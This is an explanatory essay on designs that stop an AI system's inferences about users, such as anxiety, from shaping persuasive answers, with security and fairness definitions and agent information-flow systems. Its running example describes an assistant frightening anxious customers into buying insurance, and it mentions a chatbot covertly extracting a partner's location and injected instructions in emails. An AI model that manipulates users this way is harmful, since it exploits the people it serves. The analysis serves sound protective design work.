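# Keeping inferred user traits apart from persuasive output: firewall designs and their limits in learned systems

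## Inferred traits, persuasion and the idea of a firewall

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and, increasingly, recommend things to buy. What people type into these systems also reveals a lot about them, including things they never stated. An *inferred trait* is any property of the user that the system estimates from what they type, such as a personality trait, mood, belief, vulnerability or demographic group. *Persuasive output* is output that can change a user's belief or choice through its selection of content, framing, tone or timing. The same system often infers traits and produces persuasive output, and people working on computer security, fairness, incentives, and advertising policy and law have proposed ways to keep the traits from shaping the output. "Firewall" is a convenient but not established term for any arrangement with that aim.

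Suppose two people ask an assistant whether their travel insurer's extra medical cover is worth £40. One has spent the past month asking about palpitations and whether a headache could be a tumour, while the other has mostly asked about football. Their trips, policies and actual health are alike. An assistant that can tell the anxious user from the calm one could still give both the same figures on price and risk. Or it could open its answer to the anxious user by describing a stranded patient with a six-figure hospital bill, because that opening sells more cover to anxious people. Every sentence of that answer might be true, and since each user sees only their own answer, neither can compare the two.

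### Where the estimate comes from and where it sits

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. To produce an answer, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the network on a very large amount of writing. What people write depends on who they are, so learning to predict the next word also gives the network some ability to infer the writer's traits, without anyone having to build a trait detector. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre particular to Melbourne. GPT-4 named the city.

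A system's *user model* is whatever it holds about a user. It may be a stored profile, a record with fields like those advertisers have long kept. It may be a memory summary, which the system writes in prose and feeds back to the network in later conversations. Or it may exist only as a pattern in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a conversation.

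According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, in 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. Since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats unprompted, and the 2026 version extends it and shows users a summary that they can correct. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited memory entries in the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of the entries followed a message with no request to save anything. They detected requests by matching keywords, so they will have missed some oddly worded ones, and they collected the histories in February 2026, before the newest version. They also found that the process turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. An anxious user's month of questions about headaches could become a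 standing note about their health.

A note of that kind goes beyond what the user said. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish memory, the facts a system extracts from a user's messages, from inference, the conclusions it draws from those facts. In their example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave message to her manager. The facts are that she woke with a fever again and can send a client some work tonight. From these, their software infers with 78% confidence that she may feel work pressure while sick.

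The distinction matters for a firewall because an engineer can find and withhold a stored conclusion. Deleting the note "worries about health" from the insurance assistant's memory is easy. But if the assistant can still read the month of chats, or if the user phrases the insurance question anxiously, the network can make the same inference again while it composes the answer.

### How well models infer traits

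The evidence is strongest for demographic facts. Staab and colleagues labelled 520 public Reddit profiles by hand for eight attributes, such as location, income and relationship status, and had nine language models guess the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, ranging from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Because the researchers inferred the labels from the profiles themselves, these figures measure agreement with a careful human who also had a search engine. GPT-4 cost about a hundredth as much as the human labelling.

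They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that strips out details such as places, ages and organizations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still far too high for text with no place names in it. The anonymizer helped most where users had stated the attribute outright. Accuracy dropped by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels and by about 8 on the hardest, a small group where a reader has to reason from context.

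The Reddit evidence dates from 2023 and does not cover chats with an assistant. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 donors in the same four countries and checked a model's guesses against the donors' own survey answers. They first removed every message that a filter flagged as an explicit statement of age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. From the remaining messages, an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, predicted country with a weighted F1 of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. (F1 combines false alarms and misses in one score, and 1 is perfect.) Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For the typical user whose country or gender the model got right, the first 5% of the history was enough. Language explains part of the country result,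 since writing in Portuguese identifies a Brazilian user even after filtering.

The model took technical topics as a sign that a user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It labelled 165 of 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Wrong estimates like these can shape an answer just as right ones can. If the insurance assistant mistakes a calm user for an anxious one, it will mention the hospital bill, as it would to an anxious user. A firewall therefore has to block estimates whether or not they are true, and measures of inference accuracy understate how much it has to block.

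None of this shows that a model can identify an anxious person. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits, the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Low emotional stability is the closest of these to anxiety, and the results for it conflict.

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort each person into one of three classes on each trait. The model beat chance in several cases but not all. Its accuracy on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher, in relative terms, than the baseline. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, puts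 the best accuracy at 61%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equal classes. She reports that emotional stability was among the easier traits to infer and that longer histories helped.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested language models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation between a model's scores and the speakers' own questionnaire answers was only 0.27, which means the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in those answers. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) got stronger results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, where seven commercial models scored spoken streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, such as how well a person's self-rating agrees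 with someone else's rating of them. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Wright and colleagues got their best agreement by averaging the scores of several models, and the interview study relied on a ten-item questionnaire, which measures each trait only roughly.

The diary study bears most directly on the insurance example. According to the University of Michigan's public summary, *Say what's on your mind*, the models' scores for the 160-odd participants predicted their emotions, their stress and whether they had a mental health diagnosis. The summary also suggests that AI may judge people better than their friends and family do, but the study did not make that comparison, because the researchers did not collect ratings from friends or family.

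All of these systems worked from existing text, but an assistant can also ask users questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot inferred personality best when instructed to draw out relevant information, with a mean correlation of 0.443. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out where its partner lived and the partner's age and sex. The partners were also language models, instructed not to reveal this information, and the chatbot's guesses were right 59% of the time.

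Some models infer user traits from almost no evidence. *DAIQ* (Demographic Attribute Inference from Questions; Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 212 questions that gave no clue to the asker, such as "How do insurance companies determine coverage?" The models were asked to guess the asker's gender, race, income, education and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The response rate for each attribute was the share of questions on which a model named a value, and it should have been zero. Grok-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Mini came close to 100%, usually guessing male, white, urban, well-off and educated, while GPT-5 almost always abstained.

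The near-100% rates partly measure compliance with the prompt, which asked for a choice between two values and did not offer "unknown". When a second prompt allowed "unknown" and warned against stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. A more telling test by Panda and colleagues compared a model's ordinary answer to a question with answers it wrote for a man and for a woman. In the three models they report, the ordinary answer was closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The differences were small (where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a man, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's), but they appeared whether the model had guessed a man or a woman, so a general male default does not explain them.

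If the two insurance customers type the same words, an inference from the question alone would tilt both answers the same way. The assistant can treat them differently only if their wording differs or if it has their history or a stored note.

### How training ties traits to answers

A network that can estimate a user's trait does not necessarily use the estimate; that depends on its training. A conventional recommender might have one component that profiles the customer and another that writes the pitch, with an engineer deciding what passes between them. A language model has no such division because *end-to-end training* adjusts all parts of a system together to improve one final score. No part has a fixed role, and no single connection carries an inferred trait such as anxiety from one part to another.

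After initial training on text, developers usually tune the model to produce answers that people prefer. Staab and colleagues describe the common method as fine-tuning a raw language model against a model of human preferences that penalizes harmful output. Such a *reward model* learns from human judgments of answers and scores new ones. Reinforcement learning then has the language model produce many answers and adjusts its weights to raise their average score *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is the answer. Any trace of the user's anxiety is in *x*. If different answers score best with anxious and calm users, a model that tells the two apart can outscore one that does not, so training favours making this distinction even if nobody asked for it.

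Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is whether the user buys the extra cover, and that half the users are anxious and half are calm. After a plain answer, 15% of each group buy. After an alarming answer, 30% of anxious users buy, but only 10% of calm users do, because the alarm puts them off.

| Policy | Anxious users who buy | Calm users who buy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer to everyone | 15% | 15% | 15% |
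| Alarming answer to everyone | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Alarming answer to anxious users only | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |

Tailoring scores highest, so training on this score encourages it. The last row assumes a perfect estimate. If the assistant guesses wrong equally often for both groups, the advantage over alarming everyone shrinks as errors increase and disappears at 75% accuracy. An assistant that acted only on its confident guesses could do better, but modest accuracy does not necessarily make an assistant more persuasive.

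### The argument for a firewall

The case for separating traits from persuasion rests on four premises:

1. Knowing a user's traits makes harmful persuasion easier.
2. Cutting the flow of traits into persuasive output would prevent that harm.
3. The cut can be enforced.
4. Its costs are acceptable.

Someone can accept any three and still reject the conclusion, and the sections that follow test each.

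The inference experiments show that some demographic facts can be inferred reliably, and personality less consistently. They don't measure how much this knowledge helps a persuader, which the claim about easier persuasion also depends on.

Cutting the trait off from the output may not prevent the harm, as the invented numbers show. If an assistant can no longer use the trait but is still scored on selling cover, its best remaining policy is to alarm everyone. The anxious user gets the same answer as before, and the calm user now gets it too. A firewall removes the targeting but not the incentive to alarm people, so in cases like this one the training score would have to change as well.

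End-to-end training makes a firewall hard to enforce. Staab and colleagues, and later Zaman and Garimella, removed what users had said about themselves and found that much of the information remained, spread through topic and phrasing. A filter strong enough to remove all of it might also remove the insurance question.

A firewall could make some answers less helpful, since an anxious user may be better off with an answer that is gentler or that says plainly how rare the bad outcome is. Companies also regard use of the user model as the point of the product. OpenAI, for example, describes a test of ChatGPT's memory that rewards the model for correctly using information about the user. Users seem to want something narrower than a total ban. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The participants were more curious than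 distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They were generally content for the company that runs the assistant to use such inferences, but much less content for advertisers and outside apps to do so. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that users would be less troubled by the insurance assistant inferring who is anxious than by an insurer having access to that inference.

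## What it means for traits and output to be separate

"Separate" has several exact meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing another. *Noninterference* comes from computer security, while statistical independence, independence given the request, and *counterfactual invariance* come from fairness research. In the formulas, *T* is the user's trait, *Q* is the request and *Y* is the output.

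### Four definitions

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for a computer that several groups of people share. They modelled the computer as a machine that takes a sequence of commands *w* and shows each user some output. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G*′,

out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* without *G*'s commands, *u*).

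Rushby (1992) puts this more simply in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, saying that nothing one party does can influence what the other later sees. For an assistant, *G* could be the background process that writes notes about the user, and *G*′ the user who reads the answers. Noninterference then means that deleting every note leaves every answer unchanged.

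Language models choose words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore require that inputs differing only in their protected part give the same probability distribution of visible outputs. They allow one exception: the protected part may affect whether the program finishes. A firewall's designer might not want that exception, since a user can notice that an answer never came.

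Statistical independence compares groups of users. It holds if, for every output *y*,

P(*Y* = *y* | *T* = anxious) = P(*Y* = *y* | *T* = calm).

Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. In an example from *Fairness in AI* (2024), an employer who hires 10 of 20 male applicants must also hire 5 of 10 female ones. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much knowing *Y* tells about *T*:

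I(*T*; *Y*) = Σ p(*t*, *y*) log₂( p(*t*, *y*) / (p(*t*) p(*y*)) ).

It is zero exactly when *T* and *Y* are independent. For a trait with two values it is at most 1.

Independence given the request makes the same comparison, but only among people who asked for the same thing:

P(*Y* = *y* | *T* = anxious, *Q* = *q*) = P(*Y* = *y* | *T* = calm, *Q* = *q*).

Its counterpart in fairness research is conditional statistical parity. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), an employer who meets that standard may hire groups at different rates if a legitimate factor, such as education or experience, accounts for the difference. For an assistant, the legitimate factor is the request.

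Counterfactual invariance is about one person, and what the system would have told that person if the trait had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the original formula. Let *Z* be everything else observed about the person, and let *Y*(*t*′) be the output the system would have given if the trait had been *t*′. Then for every *y* and every *t*′,

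P(*Y*(*t*) = *y* | *Z* = *z*, *T* = *t*) = P(*Y*(*t*′) = *y* | *Z* = *z*, *T* = *t*).

Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model. One estimates the person's unobserved background from the known facts, sets the trait to *t*′, updates everything the trait affects, and computes the output.

That third step explains why ignoring a trait is not enough. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race without using race as an input. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the pricing model fixes the problem, because the model can then discount the preference for red that comes from race. A system may therefore need to know a trait to cancel its effect.

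Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, adapted the idea to open-ended text. They write two prompts, *x* and *x*′, that differ only in the words expressing the trait, and require for every *h*

P(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x*) ≈ P(*H*(*Y*) = *h* | *x*′).

*H* extracts an answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, so a changed pronoun does not count as a difference. This version of the definition keeps the request fixed, whereas Kusner and colleagues let the request change if the trait affects it. Demir and colleagues studied only race and gender, for which changing a word, such as "female" to "male", is often enough to produce the second prompt. Changing a word cannot turn an anxious person's month of chats into a calm person's, so applying the definition to psychological traits extends their work.

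### The definitions applied to the insurance assistant

Suppose that half of an assistant's users are anxious and half are calm. Of the anxious users, 80% ask about insurance and 20% about travel. For the calm users, the proportions are reversed. The assistant answers from the request alone.

Before seeing an answer, an observer guessing whether its reader is anxious has a 50% chance of being right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. An answer about insurance raises the probability that the reader is anxious to 80%, and one about travel lowers it to 20%. Either way, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the output and the trait share about 0.28 bits of information.

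Statistical independence fails, and restoring it would require giving some people answers to questions they did not ask. Noninterference and independence given the request both hold. Counterfactual invariance holds if the request stays fixed, but fails in its original form. If everyone who would ask about insurance when calm would also ask when anxious, then 60 of every 80 anxious users who asked about insurance would have asked about travel had they been calm, and would have received a different answer.

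Suppose half of the people who ask the insurance question in the same words are anxious. The assistant opens with the stranded patient and the hospital bill for 70% of the anxious users and 30% of the calm ones. Seeing that opening raises the probability that the user is anxious from 50% to 70%, which reduces the uncertainty about the trait from 1 bit to 0.88 bits. The framing and the trait therefore share about 0.12 bits of information.

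A firewall should forbid this fear-based framing and permit the assistant that only answers what people ask, yet the harmless assistant's output shares more than twice as many bits with users' traits. The figure also depends on who is asking. In the first population, 80% of the people who ask about insurance are anxious, and among them the same treatment would give only 0.08 bits, so a low total does not show that a system treats people alike.

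Because the words are identical, this assistant must be relying on something like a stored note. The definitions give different verdicts on it, on the harmless assistant and on a third that has no notes but frames its answer by anxious wording:

| Definition | Answers from the request alone | Frames by a stored note | Frames by anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference from stored notes | Holds | Broken | Holds |
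| Statistical independence | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Independence given the request | Holds | Broken | Depends on what counts as the request |
| Counterfactual invariance, request free to change | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Counterfactual invariance, request held fixed | Holds | Broken | Broken |

The last column is awkward for language models, which can infer a good deal from phrasing. If *Q* is the exact text, a system that reads nothing else automatically satisfies independence given the request, however it treats anxious people. The definition restricts such a system only if *Q* is the underlying question, "is this cover worth £40?" Someone then has to decide which differences in wording belong to the question. Goguen and Meseguer leave this problem out, writing that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorized information from authorized information.

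*T* can also mean either the real trait or the system's estimate of it. The 70% and 30% above could come from an assistant that frightens everyone its notes mark as anxious, if the notes are right 70% of the time for both anxious and non-anxious users. The framing then shares 0.12 bits with the users' real anxiety but a full bit with the notes. An auditor who compared the answers with users' own accounts of their anxiety would find a weak link, even though the assistant acted on its notes every time. If the notes were no better than chance, the auditor would find no link. Noninterference avoids this problem because it treats the stored note itself as the protected input.

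Statistical definitions can mislead in other ways too. Suppose the assistant mentions the hospital bill to 70% of anxious young users and 30% of calm young users, and reverses those rates for old users. If the four groups are the same size, half the anxious users and half the calm users see the bill. The framing is then independent of anxiety given the request, yet each user's chance of seeing the bill depends on their anxiety. Conversely, an assistant that mentions hospital bills to everyone in a country with expensive medical care will appear to track anxiety if people there are more anxious. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, calls the causal relation information flow, which is what a firewall is meant to stop, and distinguishes it from mere information sharing.

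*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to measure how much one piece of information influences a language model's answer. The tester removes that information, keeps everything else fixed, samples four more answers and checks whether the original answer comes back. This detects whether the answer depends on the information, but not what happens inside the network. Information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. If a tester compared only the final recommendations, an assistant that told both customers to buy the cover would pass, even if it had frightened one of them into buying.

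### Selection, framing, tone and timing

All these definitions depend on what *Y* includes. The insurance assistant could use anxiety to choose which facts or products to mention, such as the policy with the largest medical limit. It could frame the same fact differently, saying either that 1 traveller in 200 makes a claim or that 199 in 200 do not. It could take an urgent or a soothing tone. Or it could use the same words for everyone but time them differently, offering the cover to the anxious user at midnight, just after a question about palpitations.

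The influence of selection is easy to overlook because every selected item can be acceptable on its own. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for systems that draw on personal records. If the answer depends only on the query, the policy and the records the policy admits, then changing the excluded records cannot change the distribution of answers. The paper presents this as a property of a suitable architecture, which a language model does not automatically have. The premise fails if excluded text affects which admitted records the system retrieves. For example, a note about health worries might never reach the model that writes the answer but still cause the search component to fetch the story of the stranded patient.

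Demir and colleagues' *H* covers most of selection, framing and tone. It leaves out timing because it describes the content of a response, not when a company decides to send it. Goguen and Meseguer's machine processes commands in order but has no clock, so an engineer who wanted noninterference to cover the midnight offer would have to treat the time of sending as part of the output.

### Using a trait and changing it

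All four definitions concern the effect of the trait on the output, but persuasive output can also change a trait, such as how anxious the reader is. If everyone asks the same insurance question and the assistant alarms them all equally, it satisfies every definition above but may still make its users more anxious. An assistant can also use a trait without changing it, as when it writes simply for a ten-year-old.

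Over several conversations, the two effects can combine. An alarming answer on Monday may lead a calm user to ask about insurance on Tuesday. If the assistant answers Tuesday's question using only its wording, independence given the request holds on both days, even though Monday's answer prompted Tuesday's request. Conditioning on the request assumes that the request is the user's own, which becomes less true the longer the assistant has been talking to them.

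Forbidding the assistant to change any trait would not work either, because beliefs are traits and any successful persuasion changes a belief. Whether training gives a system a reason to make people more anxious (an *instrumental control incentive*) is a separate question from whether the system may use information about their anxiety.

### Declassification

An assistant that answers questions cannot fully protect the trait. In the example, just asking about insurance raises the odds that a user is anxious to 80:20, so an assistant denied everything that reveals anxiety could not read the question. Letting it read the question is already a *declassification*, a deliberate, limited release of protected information.

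Security researchers met the same difficulty in ordinary software. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that strict noninterference rules out a program that reports an average salary, and even one that checks a password, because a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions by attaching conditions to noninterference. Rushby describes a trusted "Downgrader" as the only path through which information may move from a higher level of secrecy to a lower one. He adds that Goguen and Meseguer's first method for specifying such paths was incorrect, and that a satisfactory treatment took several more years.

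Strict rules about data flow measurably reduce the performance of current AI agents. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that rejects any plan whose data flows break its rules. Turning the rules on cut the agent's score on a benchmark of office-style tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Rules about untrusted data caused most of the drop and rules about secret data caused less, so the drop is not an estimate of how much protecting traits would reduce performance. It does suggest that many ordinary tasks need some flow that a strict rule forbids.

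Sabelfeld and Sands sort releases by what information goes out, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They also discuss an exact condition called delimited release, which carries over well to user traits. Let *d*(*t*) be the part of profile *t* that the policy releases. Then for any two profiles *t* and *t*′,

if *d*(*t*) = *d*(*t*′), the same request must give the same distribution of outputs.

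The released facts are the only part of a user's profile that may affect the answers they receive. If the policy releases nothing, this is ordinary noninterference from the profile, and if it releases everything, there is no firewall.

Meeting the condition takes more than releasing only approved facts. *VERONICA* (2020) gives a short program that may publish a person's day and month of birth but not the year. It publishes the day if the person was born after 2000 and the month otherwise. Both facts are on the approved list, but the choice between them reveals whether the person was born after 2000. Delimited release rules the program out because two people with the same day and month but different years can get different outputs. Similarly, the insurance assistant could use the user's anxiety to choose between two true, approved sentences, one about hospital bills and one about how rarely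 people claim.

Small releases can also add up. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that reveals at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits gets the whole number by asking for different ones each time. An assistant that released one fact about its user per conversation would release most of the profile within a year. The number of bits released also doesn't measure harm, since "child or adult" and "anxious or calm" are each at most one bit.

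Garby and colleagues make each override an explicit instruction in the program, so an auditor can find it. They also prove that relaxing a label about trustworthiness leaves the guarantee about secrecy intact. An auditor can therefore see where the program releases information, but deciding whether it should do so takes judgment that a proof can't replace.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user writes that they panic about illness and asks for plain odds and no horror stories. This preference is better read as part of the request, and the anxiety as information that the user, whose information it is, has released. Strict noninterference from the trait would instead require the assistant to ignore the preference. The user released the information for a purpose, which covers being gentle about a headache but not picking them out for an insurance offer. A firewall that marked the anxiety as public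 once the user mentioned it would allow both, so the release needs to limit where the assistant may use the information as well as what information it may use.

A child who asks how vaccines work should probably get simpler wording than a doctor would. In Demir and colleagues' evaluation, an answer loses marks if it presupposes less ability because of the person's race or gender, but the formula does not distinguish this from the same adjustment made to help a child. The system may also mistake an adult writing in a second language for a child and give a patronizing answer. A narrow release helps here. The assistant could receive the instruction "use simple wording" instead of an age, and the user could switch it off. The simpler wording should still convey the same facts, or the reading level becomes another way to select which facts the user sees.

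Suppose the travel policy excludes heart conditions, and a customer mentioned being diagnosed with one in an earlier chat. A warning about the exclusion would be valuable to this customer and mostly clutter to everyone else. Demir and colleagues would not require identical answers here, because they call a pair of prompts "dependent" when the attribute changes what a correct answer contains, for instance by changing a health or risk assessment. The diagnosis changes whether the insurer will pay. Anxiety, in the original example, changes how likely the customer is to buy, but not the price or the risk. A reasonable rule would let a trait affect an answer when it changes what is true or useful for that person, but not when it changes only how easily they can be persuaded.

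That rule doesn't settle every case. A gambling problem makes a person easier to sell bets to, but it is also a reason to keep betting offers away from them. The same estimate could be used to protect this user or to exploit them. Showing a warning to everyone avoids the need for an estimate, and this may be the best answer when the warning is brief and calm. It works less well when the warning is frightening or when there are many warnings.

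### Who decides what is relevant

Every definition leaves this decision to human judgment. Kusner and colleagues take the choice of protected attributes as given. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) counts a factor as legitimate if ethics or law can justify it, so a designer must still find that justification. Demir and colleagues had a language model sort 2,582 pairs of prompts under a policy they had developed with domain experts. It judged that 1,737 pairs called for the same answer, 379 called for different answers, and either approach was acceptable for the other 466. So even for race and gender, about a third of the pairs did not clearly call for the same answer. The researchers say that such labels contain disputable value judgments, and they plan to withhold their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting them as ground truth.

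A seller can also exploit the choice of what *Q* includes. *Machine learning fairness notions* warns that a decision maker can game conditional parity by choosing which factors count as legitimate, and recommends leaving that choice to domain experts or legal officers. An insurer could argue that anxious customers value peace of mind more, so the need for reassurance is part of the request and the story of the stranded patient responds to it. Once *Q* includes "wants reassurance", the framing may no longer depend on anxiety given *Q*, and the assistant could then pass with the same sales pitch.

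## Separate components joined by a narrow interface

Once someone has decided which facts about a user may affect an answer, the most literal way to enforce the decision is to split the assistant in two. One component, the profiler, holds the user model. Another, the writer, composes the recommendations. They communicate only through an *interface*, the set of messages that one component may pass to another, and a gate blocks everything else. For the travel insurance question, the design would work like this:

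1. The profiler reads the customer's past chats and stores its conclusions, including "worries about health".
2. The customer asks whether the extra medical cover is worth £40. The question goes to the writer, which has never seen the chats.
3. The gate holds a list of settings that the writer may receive, such as three reading levels and 16 tones.
4. The profiler picks a value for each setting. The gate passes values that are on the list and drops anything else.
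5. The writer composes an answer from the question, the product facts and the settings, and keeps no memory of them afterwards.

If the list is empty, changing the stored note cannot change the answer, so noninterference from stored notes holds. This depends only on the wiring between the two networks, not on how they were trained. The writer can still infer traits from the wording of the question. A stricter version would first convert the question into a form with fields for product, price and destination, but would lose any information that didn't fit those fields.

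*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for assistants that deal with outside agents. One filter converts the agents' messages into a structured protocol. A second filter makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant receives it, following rules learned from demonstrations. This second filter has no access to the assistant's query or the outside agents' messages, so a manipulative message cannot influence it. The designers added it because assistants tend to disclose more than a request requires, even when nobody is attacking them. The same isolation would help guard against persuasion, since the filter could not select facts to suit a particular sale without access to the query.

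### The Chinese wall

Financial firms already had rules of this kind for people. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) models a market analyst who must not advise one company while knowing the secrets of its competitor. All the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. After opening Oil Company A's, the analyst may still open a bank's, but not Oil Company B's. Access therefore depends on what the analyst has already read, which the computer has to record, whereas military rules of the time compared a reader's clearance with a document's classification.

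To apply this to an assistant, one could put users' inferred traits and the seller's sales brief in the same conflict class, so that a component that had read either one could not then read the other. For example, a component that had read that a user was anxious could write a gentle answer about palpitations, but could not then read the brief for selling extra cover.

Secrets can still leak indirectly when only reading is restricted. One analyst could copy Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, where an analyst working for Oil Company B could find them. Brewer and Nash therefore also bar anyone who can read private information in one dataset from writing to another. In an assistant, a shared log or search index might play the same role as the bank's files. The rule is severe because a component that can read private data from two datasets can write to neither.

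Sanitized information, which has had its origin disguised, may flow freely. The model assumes that effective sanitizing is possible and does not cover what a reader could infer from the result. Preventing such inference is the hard part for a firewall around traits, because even an instruction like "Use a reassuring tone" is a sanitized profile from which a writer can guess a good deal about the user.

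The access record also covers only what someone opened on the computer, not what a language model learned in training. If the insurer trained the writing model on past sales, the model's weights may already reflect which opening lines worked on anxious customers, and no access record would show it.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches the restriction to the data instead of the reader. Every value carries a label, and the system works out the label of anything derived from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds, a confidentiality label (public or secret) and an integrity label (trusted or untrusted). SPA, the agent that Girrens and Wang built to reject rule-breaking plans, combines the labels of two inputs as

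(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (*c*₁ ⊔ *c*₂, *i*₁ ⊓ *i*₂),

where *c* is secrecy and *i* is trustworthiness. The result is at least as secret as either input and no more trustworthy than either.

This rule is drastic for language models, because it is hard to tell which input words shaped which output words. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft agent that gives a model's response the combined labels of all the text the model has just read. If the insurance writer reads a page of product facts and the line "worries about health", its whole answer, including the price, counts as derived from a trait. SPA likewise treats a summary of a secret as secret. It also stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later query retrieves the result, so the label isn't lost between queries.

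Both systems limit the spread by hiding values from the planner, the component that decides what to do next. A FIDES planner can forward an email by referring to a variable that holds it, without reading the text. SPA's planner sees only a description of each stored result, which the planner wrote before the result existed. In a test of related office tasks spread over several queries, with the flow rules off, hiding the stored contents from the planner lowered SPA's score only from 65.9% to 62.5%.

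With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages. Its formal guarantee is *explicit secrecy*, meaning secret data cannot flow directly into a public place. It does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. A note about health worries could still decide whether the agent fetches the story of the stranded patient or a price table. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would in effect stop an agent from writing anywhere public after reading anything secret. SPA closes part of the gap, since every step inside an "if" inherits the label of the condition. FIDES also leaves out timing, so it would miss the offer sent at midnight.

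Using labels against persuasion would take some redesign. A confidentiality rule stops a secret from reaching someone who may not read it. Anxious customers may read about their own anxiety, so the rule would let through an answer that uses it to frighten them. A firewall needs labels for purpose, such as "may shape support, may not shape sales". The existing machinery could carry these labels, but FIDES in its published form checks its rules before the agent uses a tool and treats replies to the user as inconsequential. The check would have to move to the reply. Costa and colleagues allow for this, and SPA already does it, blanking out any item that breaks a rule.

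SPA also depends on the honesty of whoever sets the labels and policies, which in the insurance case is the company selling the cover. An outside auditor would therefore have to check the labels and policies as well as the software that applies them.

### Giving the user the profile

One response is to take the profile away from the seller. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches what someone does on their computer and writes statements about them, each with a confidence score. One statement, with a confidence of 0.5, was that an author was struggling with part of the paper. Users can edit or delete the statements, and other applications can query them. When 18 people judged the statements the program drew from their email, they rated about 76% accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. The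 design keeps the data on the user's device, although the researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter language model on secure servers.

Keeping a profile on the device determines who stores it, but doesn't change how it affects an answer. Shaikh and colleagues suggest automatically adding relevant statements from the profile to a user's ChatGPT prompts, which would send those statements to the remote model. A profile built from everything on a person's screen is also much broader than any a travel insurer could compile, so a poorly designed gate could release more.

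Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, propose that users should hold an "intent layer", where they state how they want services to treat them at the moment, for example by asking for no emotionally intense content this week. They distinguish this layer from profiles that describe the user, whether hidden ones that platforms use to predict and sell or readable ones of the kind that chatbots keep.

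With an intent layer, the writer would receive an instruction, such as "no horror stories", instead of an estimate of the customer's anxiety. The instruction still hints at anxiety, since people who give it are probably more anxious than average. Liu and colleagues also say that an assistant with access to many parts of someone's life may infer things the person never disclosed, and that the layer would not replace platforms' own profiles. An insurer with its own record of the customer's clicks could therefore keep tailoring its offers.

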